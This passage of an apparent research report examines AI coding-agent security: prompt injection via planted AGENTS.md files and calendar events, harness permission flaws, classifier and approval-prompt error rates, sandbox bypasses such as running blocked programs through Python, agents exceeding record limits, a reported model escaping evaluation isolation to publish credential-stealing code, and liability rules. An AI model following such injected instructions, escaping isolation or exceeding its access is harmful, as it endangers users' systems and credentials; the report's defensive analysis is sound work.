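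Weak checks on file paths let an agent reach files outside the folder it should work in. The security company Wiz found one such flaw, GhostApproval, in six coding assistants. It relied on symbolic links, which are files that point to another place on the computer. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed it, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*.

Faulty permission checks let a harness run actions that it should have blocked or asked about. In the command-line version of Copilot, declining an extension's permission prompt also turned off tool approvals for the rest of the session. GitHub has fixed this. OWASP LA's *Breaking AI Code Editors* (2026) also lists escapes from automatic approval among its findings. Phoenix Security reported a related problem in Claude Code, where three parts passed unchecked text to the shell. Anthropic replied that the behaviour of one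 of them was by design.

In the last class, outside text triggers a privileged action. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could run code with the developer's privileges by placing instructions in data that an MCP server fetched for Cursor. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Cursor fixed this flaw, called CurXecute, in July 2025. The attack began by getting the model to follow the attacker's instructions, but it was serious because the harness let the model run code as a result.

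### What vulnerability counts leave out

WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, gives a rough idea of where such flaws are most common. A central team maintains its core, while thousands of outside developers write plugins and themes. In recent years, plugins have accounted for roughly nine in ten or more of its reported vulnerabilities, themes for most of the rest, and the core for only a handful.

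A harness that a small company writes for its own product is like a WordPress plugin, because few people work on it and hardly anyone outside looks for its flaws. Commercial harnesses are more like the WordPress core, because paid teams maintain them and many researchers examine them. But the core is more than 20 years old, while coding agents are new and change constantly. Four of the best-funded agents lacked the same one-line check, so it would be a mistake to expect them to have as few flaws as the core yet.

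Small harnesses can also inherit flaws from the lab's code inside them. Phoenix Security lists Anthropic's development kit among the software affected by the flaws it found. A company that built an email assistant around that kit would have passed the flaws on to its customers. It could remove them only by getting a corrected version from the lab and releasing its own update.

Like a store's detection rate, a count of vulnerabilities gives every item the same weight, so it is a poor measure of harm. Suppose 90 add-ons each have one flaw and 10,000 users, while the harness has one flaw and five million users. The add-ons have 99% of the flaws, but the harness flaw exposes more than five times as many people. Counts also depend on where researchers look, so a harness that nobody examines has no reported flaws.

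AIR's figure of millions of vulnerable agents measures only Plugin4Shell's potential reach, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited GhostApproval.

Attackers can also do serious damage without exploiting a flaw that such a count would include. Trent summarises a September 2026 report by the security firm Mandiant on an intrusion at a software company. An attacker hijacked a coding assistant's session, and the assistant recommended a malicious Python package. The package stole credentials, and the attacker then released the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through about 100 of the company's internal projects.

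### Instructions in a Downloads folder

Many coding agents start by reading a file called AGENTS.md, which contains a project's instructions, such as how to run its tests. The agent follows them as if they came from the user. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. It looked like ordinary engineering notes, but a section near the end contained an instruction to install a known malicious npm package. Forever, which sells monitoring for agents, stopped the installation before any code ran.

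Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever demonstrated one possible route, in which a web page saves a file of that name to the Downloads folder without a click. In tests by the news site BleepingComputer, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a notification, while Brave asked first. The attack works only if someone starts an agent in that folder.

Forever then tested the file in an isolated virtual machine. Codex followed it in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware. The file also changed Codex's settings, so its effects would have carried over to later sessions in other folders. For Claude Code, Forever wrote a different file, which tried to send the agent's traffic to Forever's server. This leaked a login token in about half of the tests. Because the two tests were different, the rates do not show how much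 safer Claude Code is (David, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, 2026). Since September, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md when a folder has no instruction file of its own (KIberblick, *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, 2026), so attackers may no longer need a separate file for each product.

Forever found that about half of its customers run a coding agent in a Downloads folder. Those customers are companies, and a company may count if only one employee does this, so the share of people at risk could be much smaller.

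Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as intended. Neither product has a bug in the usual sense, but the vendors can still change the design, and the harness is a better place to do that than the model. A more suspicious model would help, but real project files also ask agents to install packages and change settings. The harness can check facts that the text does not reveal, such as which folder the file is in and whether the user has ever approved it. It could ignore instruction files in Downloads until the user accepts them, much as operating systems hold back downloaded programs. It could also stop an agent from editing its own security settings.

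Zhu and colleagues measured how much a trust setting of this kind helps by planting attacks in projects and comparing results when the harness treated the project as trusted and as untrusted. In four harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, marking the project as untrusted cut the share of attack goals reached from 75.8% to 50.4%, and the agents still completed all of their legitimate work. A trust check is therefore worth having, but it was only a partial defense in these harnesses. Gemini CLI refused to start in an untrusted folder, which stopped every attack but also all legitimate work.

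### Overstepping without a bug

A harness with no known flaw can still let an agent exceed its limits. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces HarnessAudit-Bench, which tests for this with 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and office work. Each task sets limits on which tools and records the agents should use and what they may tell one another. The researchers recorded every step, because an agent can open files it shouldn't and still produce a correct answer.

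They tested ten configurations: seven models in OpenClaw, two Claude models in Claude Code, and GPT-5.4 in Codex. Each received a score between 0 and 1:

score = compliance × (0.7 × completion + 0.15 × valid actions + 0.15 × stability).

Compliance is the extent to which the agents stayed within the limits, and stability is how well they coped with disturbances such as injected instructions or broken tools. Because compliance multiplies everything else, an agent cannot make up for breaking the limits by finishing more work. The best configuration, Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw, scored 0.41. (The paper's text gives the best score as 0.32, but its table and formula both give 0.41.)

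The most common failure was using a suitable tool on the wrong record. In all ten configurations, agents followed limits on tools better than limits on records. For example, an accountant's AI assistant might open the wrong client's tax file while looking for an invoice. A permission rule that lets the assistant read files would not prevent this, because the rule covers the tool and not the particular file.

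Violations also increased with the number of actions an agent took. Teams of agents did worse than single agents, and their compliance with the limits on records was 0.63, compared with 0.85 for single agents, partly because each agent on a team had its own opportunities to exceed those limits. Injected instructions disrupted the agents more than broken tools did.

In Liu and colleagues' results, changing the model affected compliance more than changing the harness did, although they conclude that the harness determines how safe a deployment can be. Within OpenClaw, compliance ranged from 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moving Opus from OpenClaw to Claude Code raised its compliance only to 0.43, and moving GPT-5.4 from OpenClaw to Codex lowered its compliance from 0.53 to 0.34.

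Harnesses still matter, because one that enforced the audit rules would have made most of the violations impossible for any model. The researchers hid those rules from the agents, so a model got a good score partly by guessing where it should not go. The test mainly shows how much current harnesses rely on the model to restrain itself.

### Sandboxes and restricted credentials

Zhu and colleagues provide the best measurements of what enforced limits achieve. They gave agents coding tasks in environments that also contained attacks, and ran each task with and without a given control. All the agents used the same model, GLM-5.2. They checked separately whether the agent had done its work and whether the attacker had achieved each goal, such as receiving a planted secret.

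| Control | Attack goals reached, control off | Control on | Task checks passed, control off | Control on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| List of blocked commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
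| Limits on MCP tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |

Each control was tested with its own tasks and attacks, so the rows can't be used to rank the controls. They do show that some protection barely interferes with the agents' work. Blocking listed commands even improved that work, because some attacks had spoiled it by getting a secret signing key copied into a report.

Network isolation gave nearly complete protection but also blocked some legitimate work. In one task, the agent had to install software from a package registry, and the attack was designed to send data out during the installation. Cutting off the network prevented both the installation and the theft. Allowing connections only to the registry would probably have let the installation finish and still blocked the theft, though the agent could still have downloaded a malicious package from it.

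The average for file locations combines very different results. The limits reduced the attackers' success to zero in Codex and in gptme, a small open-source harness. They made almost no difference in Qwen Code and none in Claude Code, where attackers reached 97.5% of their goals with or without the limits. Two products that both advertise path restrictions can therefore offer very different protection, and here gptme did better than Claude Code, which is made by a frontier lab. One possible reason for the differences is that a limit on the file-editing tool does not cover a shell command that writes to the same place.

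Lists of allowed commands had a similar gap. Qwen Code blocked direct calls to an unauthorised program, but in one trial the agent ran the program through Python, which was on the list. Vendors therefore need to test every way of reaching a protected action and repeat the tests when they add a tool.

These reductions are probably larger than users would see in practice. The researchers designed each group of attacks to test a particular control, and the attacks did not adapt. A real attacker who knew which commands a harness blocked would use others. The tests also ran in simulated environments, so they measured whether attacks achieved their goals, not losses to real users.

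Isolation can also fail outright. Trent recounts that in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models in its cybersecurity evaluations had reached the real internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a Python package containing code that stole credentials. Fifteen real systems ran it before the registry removed it about an hour later.

A sandbox also cannot control what an agent does inside an online service it is allowed to use. Restricted credentials can, because the service refuses any action that the credential does not cover. The limit holds even if an attacker has taken over the whole harness, as Plugin4Shell would have allowed. If the accountant's assistant had a credential that let it write drafts but not send them, neither a malicious skill nor a hostile email could make it send her invoices to a stranger. However, she would have to send every message herself.

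Zhu and colleagues did not test restricted credentials, so the case for using them rests on this reasoning and on past incidents. In the intrusion Mandiant reported, the malicious package stole GitHub tokens before the worm spread. If each token had given access to only one project, the worm probably would have reached fewer projects, but the first infection would still have happened.

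## How much depends on how users configure agents?

A credential that lets an email assistant write drafts but not send them helps only if somebody chooses to issue it. Choices like this make up an agent's configuration, and they tend to go wrong when someone leaves the agent open to the internet, gives an add-on too much access, or turns off approval prompts. Users often inherit settings that a company chose, so not all of these mistakes are user error.

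### Agents open to the internet

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, is designed to run on its owner's computer and be controlled through a web page. If that page is reachable from the internet, strangers can find it. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 21,639 reachable installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required a secret token, so strangers could detect the agent but not use it.

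Later counts were higher and varied widely. SecurityScorecard, a security company, found 40,214 installations, 23,505 of them with an active control panel, according to Techzine. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that Censys confirmed 63,070 on 31 March. *ASTELD* (2026) cites a figure of more than 500,000 from about the same time. The eightfold gap between the last two figures suggests the scanners were counting different things.

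Far fewer installations were confirmed to be unprotected. HKU's *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, a university security alert that uses OpenClaw's original name, reports just over 900 without authentication. Attackers could take over about 15,000 of the 500,000 installations through known flaws, but those are partly failures of the harness. Evidence of harm is weaker still. SecurityScorecard linked 549 installations to earlier breach activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, but this does not show that the attacker got in through the agent.

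Better figures exist for MCP servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) probed 7,973 live servers and found that 3,233, or 41%, required no authentication. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to grant an application access to an account without sharing a password, but many of those servers used some other key. Padilla counted servers whose tools needed no credential at all in only one scan, and found 106 out of 464, or 23%. Three days later, 193 of the 464 had disappeared, so any such count soon goes out of date.

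Some servers don't need a login, such as one that offers public weather data. But Padilla also found servers that offered strangers tools for running shell commands, and the SANS Internet Storm Center reports that attackers are already scanning for open MCP servers. The people who connect their agents to these servers can do little about a missing login. If the accountant's calendar connector lacked one, only the scheduling firm could add it. The firm would not be violating the protocol, which makes authentication optional.

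Exposure is most dangerous when combined with other weak settings. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) analysed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. One post described an agent with an exposed control interface, a disabled sandbox, passwords stored as plain text and too little logging. A stranger who reached that agent could have done a lot of damage and left little trace.

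### The Salesloft Drift thefts

The best-documented case of excessive access involves Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift's owner, Salesloft, connected it to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each connection used an OAuth token, which stands in for a password. Unless a service restricts where a token works, anyone with a copy can use it.

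The attack took several months:

1. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, The Record reports.
2. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and stole customers' tokens.
3. From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts, and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, describe this stage.
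4. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

More than 700 organisations were affected. Nobody had to trick Drift's model, because the tokens worked without it.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed account of its loss. The company used Drift to let website visitors contact it. With Drift's token, the intruder could count Cloudflare's accounts, contacts and users, and then copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. That text contained 104 access tokens for Cloudflare's services. Drift probably didn't need access to every support case to provide a chat window. Cloudflare heard of the theft on 23 August, six days after it happened and three days after Salesloft had revoked the token.

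Three parties could have limited the damage:

| Party | How it could have narrowed access | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft | Protected the tokens better and asked for less data | Revoked the tokens 12 days after the thefts began |
| Salesforce | Made strict limits the default | Helped revoke the tokens and removed Drift from its store |
| Each customer | Accepted the token only from Drift's own network addresses, and removed unused connections | Okta had set an address limit; many others apparently had not |

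Okta, which sells login systems, was also a Drift customer. The intruder tried to use Okta's stolen token, but Salesforce refused it because the request came from an address that Okta had not approved, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). Okta's logs recorded the failed attempts, which is unusually direct evidence that a setting prevented harm. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) credits the same controls with protecting Okta two months later, when attackers stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight. The address restriction would not have stopped an intruder who sent the requests from Drift's own servers.

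Zscaler, another security company, lost customer data. It had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, but its token still worked during the thefts because Zscaler had not planned to retire it until late August, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. Zscaler's security chief recalled that Drift had passed the company's security questionnaire.

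Only Salesloft could secure the tokens it stored, so this was mainly a failure of the add-on, though customers' configurations contributed. Calling those customers careless would be harsh. Okta's security chief said that setting IP address limits can take days or weeks of testing, and many online services don't offer them.

### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code used to request approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone do not show that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 97% of the requests if 97% of them were harmless.

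To find out whether people notice harmful commands in approval prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused six commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped only 943.

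The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they were in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support a change it was making to its product. The evidence of fatigue within sessions is harder to dismiss, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain all of that drop, since people who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

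Many users stop reviewing individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for beginners, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. They seem to watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. This can work during a long coding task, but it is too late once the agent has sent an email.

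People may pay more attention when they have fewer decisions to make. Claude Code can present a whole plan for approval before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. However, many of the plan rejections are probably about how to do the work rather than about danger.

### Replacing the reviewer with a classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks individual actions in place of the user. The harness first applies its permission rules, and lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without further checks. Riskier actions, such as shell commands, go to the classifier, a separate model that compares each action with what the user asked for. It makes a quick decision first, then reasons more carefully about anything that looks suspicious. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to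 continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic has published several error rates:

| Test | Cases | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in Anthropic's own work | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
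| Dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not given | Missed 7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to everyday use, but it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where mistakes would have serious consequences.

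Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comes closer to measuring harm than the other tests do, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of sessions in each mode.

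Another of Anthropic's results is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it, which left its classifier little to prevent. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, 0.09% succeeded on average, which is about two successes in total if each model faced all 720.

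The maker of the accountant's email assistant would have to build or buy a check like this and test it on emails instead of shell commands.

### When the default decides

If most people keep a default setting, the company that chose it largely determines what happens to them. Researchers disagree about what OpenClaw's default was. Censys states that OpenClaw accepts connections only from the owner's own computer unless the owner changes this. Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard found it accepted connections from anywhere. If Censys is right, the owners of exposed agents, or whoever set up their servers, had changed the default, whereas if SecurityScorecard is right, many owners had exposed their agents just by installing OpenClaw. Both could be right if different ways of installing OpenClaw use different settings.

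The Drift case points more clearly to the default setting as the problem. More than 20 security companies disclosed that the thefts had affected them. When that many specialists leave the same protection unset, the most likely explanation is that it was off by default and hard to turn on.

A default loses its influence if people find it too annoying to keep. Claude Code's default was manual approval, yet by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Android's run-time prompts and npm 12's blocked install scripts also depend on users tolerating interruptions.

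Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. The change applied automatically to people who had kept manual approval, including any who read every request carefully. People who had chosen a different default got, at most, a one-time invitation to switch. The riskiest users, who had turned all checks off, may therefore be the least affected. Anthropic's comparison of harm predates the change, and the company has not published one covering the period since.

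#### Salesforce's new default

In September 2025, Salesforce changed a default to block most users from connecting outside apps that no administrator had installed. Until then, any employee of a customer could potentially connect one, according to Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce hardens connected apps security amid social engineering attacks*. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) describes how a criminal group called ShinyHunters had exploited this by persuading employees to authorise a malicious version of a Salesforce data tool. Installed apps keep working, as do most apps that a user had already authorised, according to Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025).

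The number of unapproved connections before and after the change does not seem to be public, so the change's effect on this trick is unknown. The change was not designed to stop thefts from approved suppliers, and these continued. The Gainsight attack in October 2025 affected more than 200 organisations. In June 2026, an intruder stole tokens from Klue, a business intelligence service, and used them to copy its customers' Salesforce data. The Drift thefts took place before the new default, so these later attacks do not show that it pushed criminals towards suppliers.

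### Organisations and individuals

An organisation can make these choices once for everyone. Administrators can lock Claude Code's permission mode for all staff, turn auto mode off or add actions that the classifier must always block. Garner Health, for example, set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees. Salesforce administrators can choose which employees may use each connected app, and blocking an app immediately ends its active sessions.

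An allowlist goes further by permitting only add-ons that the organisation has approved. This should keep out most lookalikes, such as the malicious skills on ClawHub, because employees could not install one on impulse. But no public study seems to compare infections in organisations with and without an allowlist, for browser extensions or agent add-ons. Such a study would also need to cover personal devices, where employees might install forbidden add-ons instead. Okta's list restricted where an approved app could connect from, not which apps employees could use, so Okta's success is not evidence for this kind of allowlist.

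An allowlist also cannot protect against an approved add-on that an attacker later takes over. Cyberhaven's extension, Drift, Gainsight and Klue would all have been on many companies' lists. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that five security companies were among Klue's affected customers. The Klue theft came ten months after the Drift theft, when security companies had good reason to know the risk.

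Individuals have no administrator, so they depend more on defaults, but they can still make some of the same choices on a smaller scale. In Anthropic's apps, a user can always allow Claude to read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. The accountant could also disconnect her calendar connector as soon as she stops using it. The same precaution would have protected Zscaler from the Drift theft.

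## Who is responsible under contracts and law?

Salesloft, Salesforce and each customer could all have limited the damage from the Drift thefts. Whether each had a duty to do so depends on voluntary industry guidance and on binding contracts and law.

### Industry guidance

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) names five groups that share responsibility for agents:

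| Group | What the Forum expects of it | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Assess the risks of likely uses, help others add safeguards, and keep improving defences against prompt injection | The lab |
| Deployers | Sandbox agents, limit their access, check inputs and outputs, watch for odd behaviour and keep logs | The company that sells the assistant |
| Tool and harness providers | Nothing; the Forum only defines them | The scheduling firm, and the lab for its part of the harness |
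| Third parties that agents deal with | Nothing definite; they "may be able to" detect what an agent has authority to do | A shop or website the assistant visits |
| Users | Decide what to use the agent for and how much access to grant | The accountant |

The Forum also defines developers in two ways, as those who build an agent or its underlying system and as those responsible for the model. The company behind the email assistant is a developer under the first definition but only a deployer under the second, which leaves nobody with a stated duty to write a secure harness.

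None of the five groups has to recheck an add-on after an update, or warn users who installed one that turns out to be malicious. Marketplaces are not among the groups, although the Forum mentions that some developers run directories of vetted tools.

By contrast, nearly everyone is responsible for limiting access. Deployers are supposed to restrict what an agent can reach, and users decide which permissions to grant. The accountant may assume that the company has limited what a skill can do, while the company may assume that she read the skill before installing it.

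Anthropic leaves a similar gap in its April 2026 post on the four layers of an agent. It concludes that security depends on choices by "every party involved" but doesn't assign any layer to a particular party. Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, reads the post as making the lab responsible for the model and the deploying organisation responsible for the other three layers. Pik's company, Backslash, sells protection for those three layers. His reading also doesn't fit Claude Code well, because Anthropic itself writes the harness, which is one of the three.

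Anthropic does assign specific security duties in a narrower document, its security model for businesses that run its agents in their own sandboxes. Anthropic protects the queue of work and keeps customers' sessions apart. The business has to store its access key safely, isolate tools from one another and delete any copies of the agent's memory left behind after a crash. Anthropic also lists what it cannot do, such as detect a compromised component inside the business's sandbox. The document is more useful than a general appeal to share responsibility, but it does not cover skill authors or marketplaces.

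The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, attempted a broader division of responsibility in May 2026, with one accountable party for each activity. Northwoods Sentinel's *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) explains that the division depends on who runs the software. If a customer uses a finished AI application, the provider is responsible for three of five layers. If the customer builds its own application on the provider's platform, the customer takes over one of those three. The boundaries are least clear when a customer writes an agent's logic but runs it on the provider's systems, and Northwoods Sentinel thinks companies in that position need to settle the boundaries in writing.

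Anthropic told NIST in March 2026 that the industry has no shared baseline for what counts as "secure enough" when an agent can access a user's accounts. It suggested that NIST describe a reasonable vetting process for marketplaces.

### What companies agree to when they build on a model

Contracts place most of the risk on the company that builds the agent. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, that company is responsible for all activity in its account. It must judge whether the model's output suits its purpose, including whether a person should review the output, and must promptly tell Anthropic if it believes someone has compromised the account. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for features that third parties offer through its services.

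Anthropic promises to defend the company if someone claims that its authorised use of Claude infringed their intellectual property, but makes no such promise about security. As far as the law allows, each side's liability for most other claims is capped at what the company paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost data and lost profits. If a thief copied its customers' mailboxes, a company that paid Anthropic $2,000 a month could therefore recover at most $24,000 from Anthropic, regardless of how many customers were affected.

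The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar limit but requires more of the builder, who must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim related to the builder's application. OpenAI disclaims responsibility for security failures in third-party services but commits to following its own stated security measures. If it breaks that commitment, the builder can also claim for indirect losses, but the total is still limited to a year's payments unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

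The labs' terms for finished products also make the customer responsible. The terms for Google's *Gemini Enterprise*, which businesses use to run agents, make the customer "solely responsible" for configuring and supervising the agents and for everything they do. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for supervising its agentic features appropriately and for what those features do. Assigning supervision to users does not make them better at it, and in Anthropic's study of approval prompts, paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

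The Chinese lab DeepSeek warns users more bluntly that its Harness software has had no security audit and that they should review plugins themselves. Few users could follow this advice, since even specialised scanners miss malicious skills and give conflicting results.

### What marketplaces promise

In the policy for its add-on directory, Anthropic promises "both initial and ongoing reviews." But in the terms that add-on developers accept, Anthropic states that it has no obligation to monitor their software, though it may test or remove an add-on at any time. Developers must maintain a way to receive reports of security flaws, investigate those reports with reasonable care, and compensate Anthropic for any claims that arise from their add-ons. The terms do not expressly require developers to warn users.

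Users get even less assurance from the labels they see. Anthropic lists a new connector as "Community" after an automatic scan. It may later choose a useful one for closer review, in which reviewers test each tool, and then label it "Verified". Anthropic warns that this "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools afterwards. Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools can do as much as those of any other connector with the same access.

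OpenAI may review or remove third-party apps in ChatGPT but does not have to, and people use the apps at their own risk. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* require developers to take reasonable security measures and to tell OpenAI promptly about flaws or breaches. OpenAI does not commit to passing those warnings on to users. The developer must cover OpenAI's losses from claims over the app, while OpenAI owes at most $100 if it harms the developer.

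Marketplaces have some reason to write terms like these. A company that accepted liability for every listing would probably list very few, and small developers would lose their audience. But under these terms, a marketplace risks little beyond its reputation when a bad add-on gets through.

### When a vendor rejects a reported flaw

A vendor's threat model is its account of which attacks a product should withstand. Vendors and researchers sometimes disagree about where it ends.

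In February 2026, the security company LayerX reported a flaw in the extensions for Claude's desktop app. The extensions are MCP servers that run on the user's computer with the user's privileges and no sandbox. LayerX put instructions in a Google Calendar event. When the user asked Claude to check the calendar and take care of whatever it found, Claude read the event and used a second extension to download and run code. LayerX gave the flaw the highest possible severity score. It argued that text from a low-risk source such as a calendar should never reach a tool that can run commands unless the user agrees.

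Anthropic replied that the attack was outside its threat model, because users choose which extensions to install on their own machines and what permissions to give them. It declined to fix the weakness at the time.

Anthropic is right that its app would be less useful if extensions could not work together. But someone who installs a calendar tool and a command tool has not obviously agreed to let strangers' invitations run commands. Anthropic's submission to NIST a month later also supports LayerX's side, because Anthropic argued there that the harness and the environment determine what an agent can do when something goes wrong. The user could remove one of the extensions, but only a change to the harness would protect everyone who uses both.

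Researchers do not always object to how a vendor limits its responsibility, as Forever Security's view of the AGENTS.md attack shows. Whether or not they object, a user who never hears of the discussion will not know that the vendor expects users to guard against the attack.

### What a lab can do about an unsafe agent

A lab that supplies a model has several ways to influence the agents that others build on it. There is little public evidence of labs using them for security.

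| Lever | What the lab can do | How labs have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Access terms | Restrict which agents may connect, and how | Anthropic barred third-party agents from using consumer subscriptions; the reason is unclear |
| Monitoring | Look for attacks and misuse in the traffic to its model | Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code |
| Certification | Review add-ons and label them | Anthropic's "Verified" label covers quality and compatibility and is not a security audit |
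| Withdrawal | Suspend an account or remove a listing | Anthropic banned the spies' accounts for security reasons; it cut off Windsurf for commercial ones |

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had built an automated attack system around Claude Code and aimed it at about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the activity, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. The people running this agent misused it deliberately, which is a different problem from an honest company having a poorly secured harness.

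Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, lost most of its direct access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was going to buy the company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

The rule on subscriptions is harder to classify. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* dates it to February 2026. People who ran OpenClaw on a Claude subscription had to switch to API keys, which Anthropic bills by use. Keeping login tokens out of other companies' software is sensible security practice, but the switch also meant heavy users would pay more.

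Both labs' contracts allow much stronger action. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes there is a risk to its services. OpenAI may do so to prevent or end a "Security Emergency", and commits to reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow. There seems to be no public case of either lab suspending an honest company because its harness was insecure. A suspension would stop the agent for all of that company's customers, so it is a poor response to one bad skill. A lab also sees only the text that reaches its model. If a script in a skill copies a mailbox to an outside server, nothing unusual may appear in the lab's records.

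### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of hardware and software products. It places most duties on the manufacturer, which is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. So a company that sells an agent under its own brand is the manufacturer, even if the agent relies mostly on another company's model. The same is true if the company provides the agent for free as part of its business.

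The Act covers a manufacturer's own servers when a product needs them to function. If the accountant installs an app to use the email assistant, the Act probably covers both the app and the company's servers behind it. If she only uses the assistant through a website, the Act probably doesn't cover it. The lab's model, which the company reaches over the internet, is also unlikely to count as part of the company's product, because the lab designed it independently.

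The Act is even harder to apply to add-ons. A scheduling firm that sells a connector for installation on customers' machines is a manufacturer, but a hobbyist who shares a skill for free, outside any business, generally is not. It is also unclear whether a skill made only of written instructions counts as software, since the Act defines software as computer code. Marketplaces may not be covered either. According to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act, merely hosting products on an open repository does not count as putting them on the market.

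Most of the Act's requirements, such as handling vulnerabilities and checking components from other suppliers, apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on sale. A manufacturer has to report two kinds of event to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

- a vulnerability in its product that attackers are already exploiting;
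- a severe incident that affects the product's security, for example one that could put malicious code on users' systems.

The manufacturer must send an initial warning within 24 hours of learning of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users. A flaw that researchers find before any attacker does, as seems to have happened with Plugin4Shell, does not trigger the first duty. Once attackers exploit a flaw, a vendor probably cannot avoid reporting it by calling it outside its threat model, because the Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit.

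### The EU AI Act

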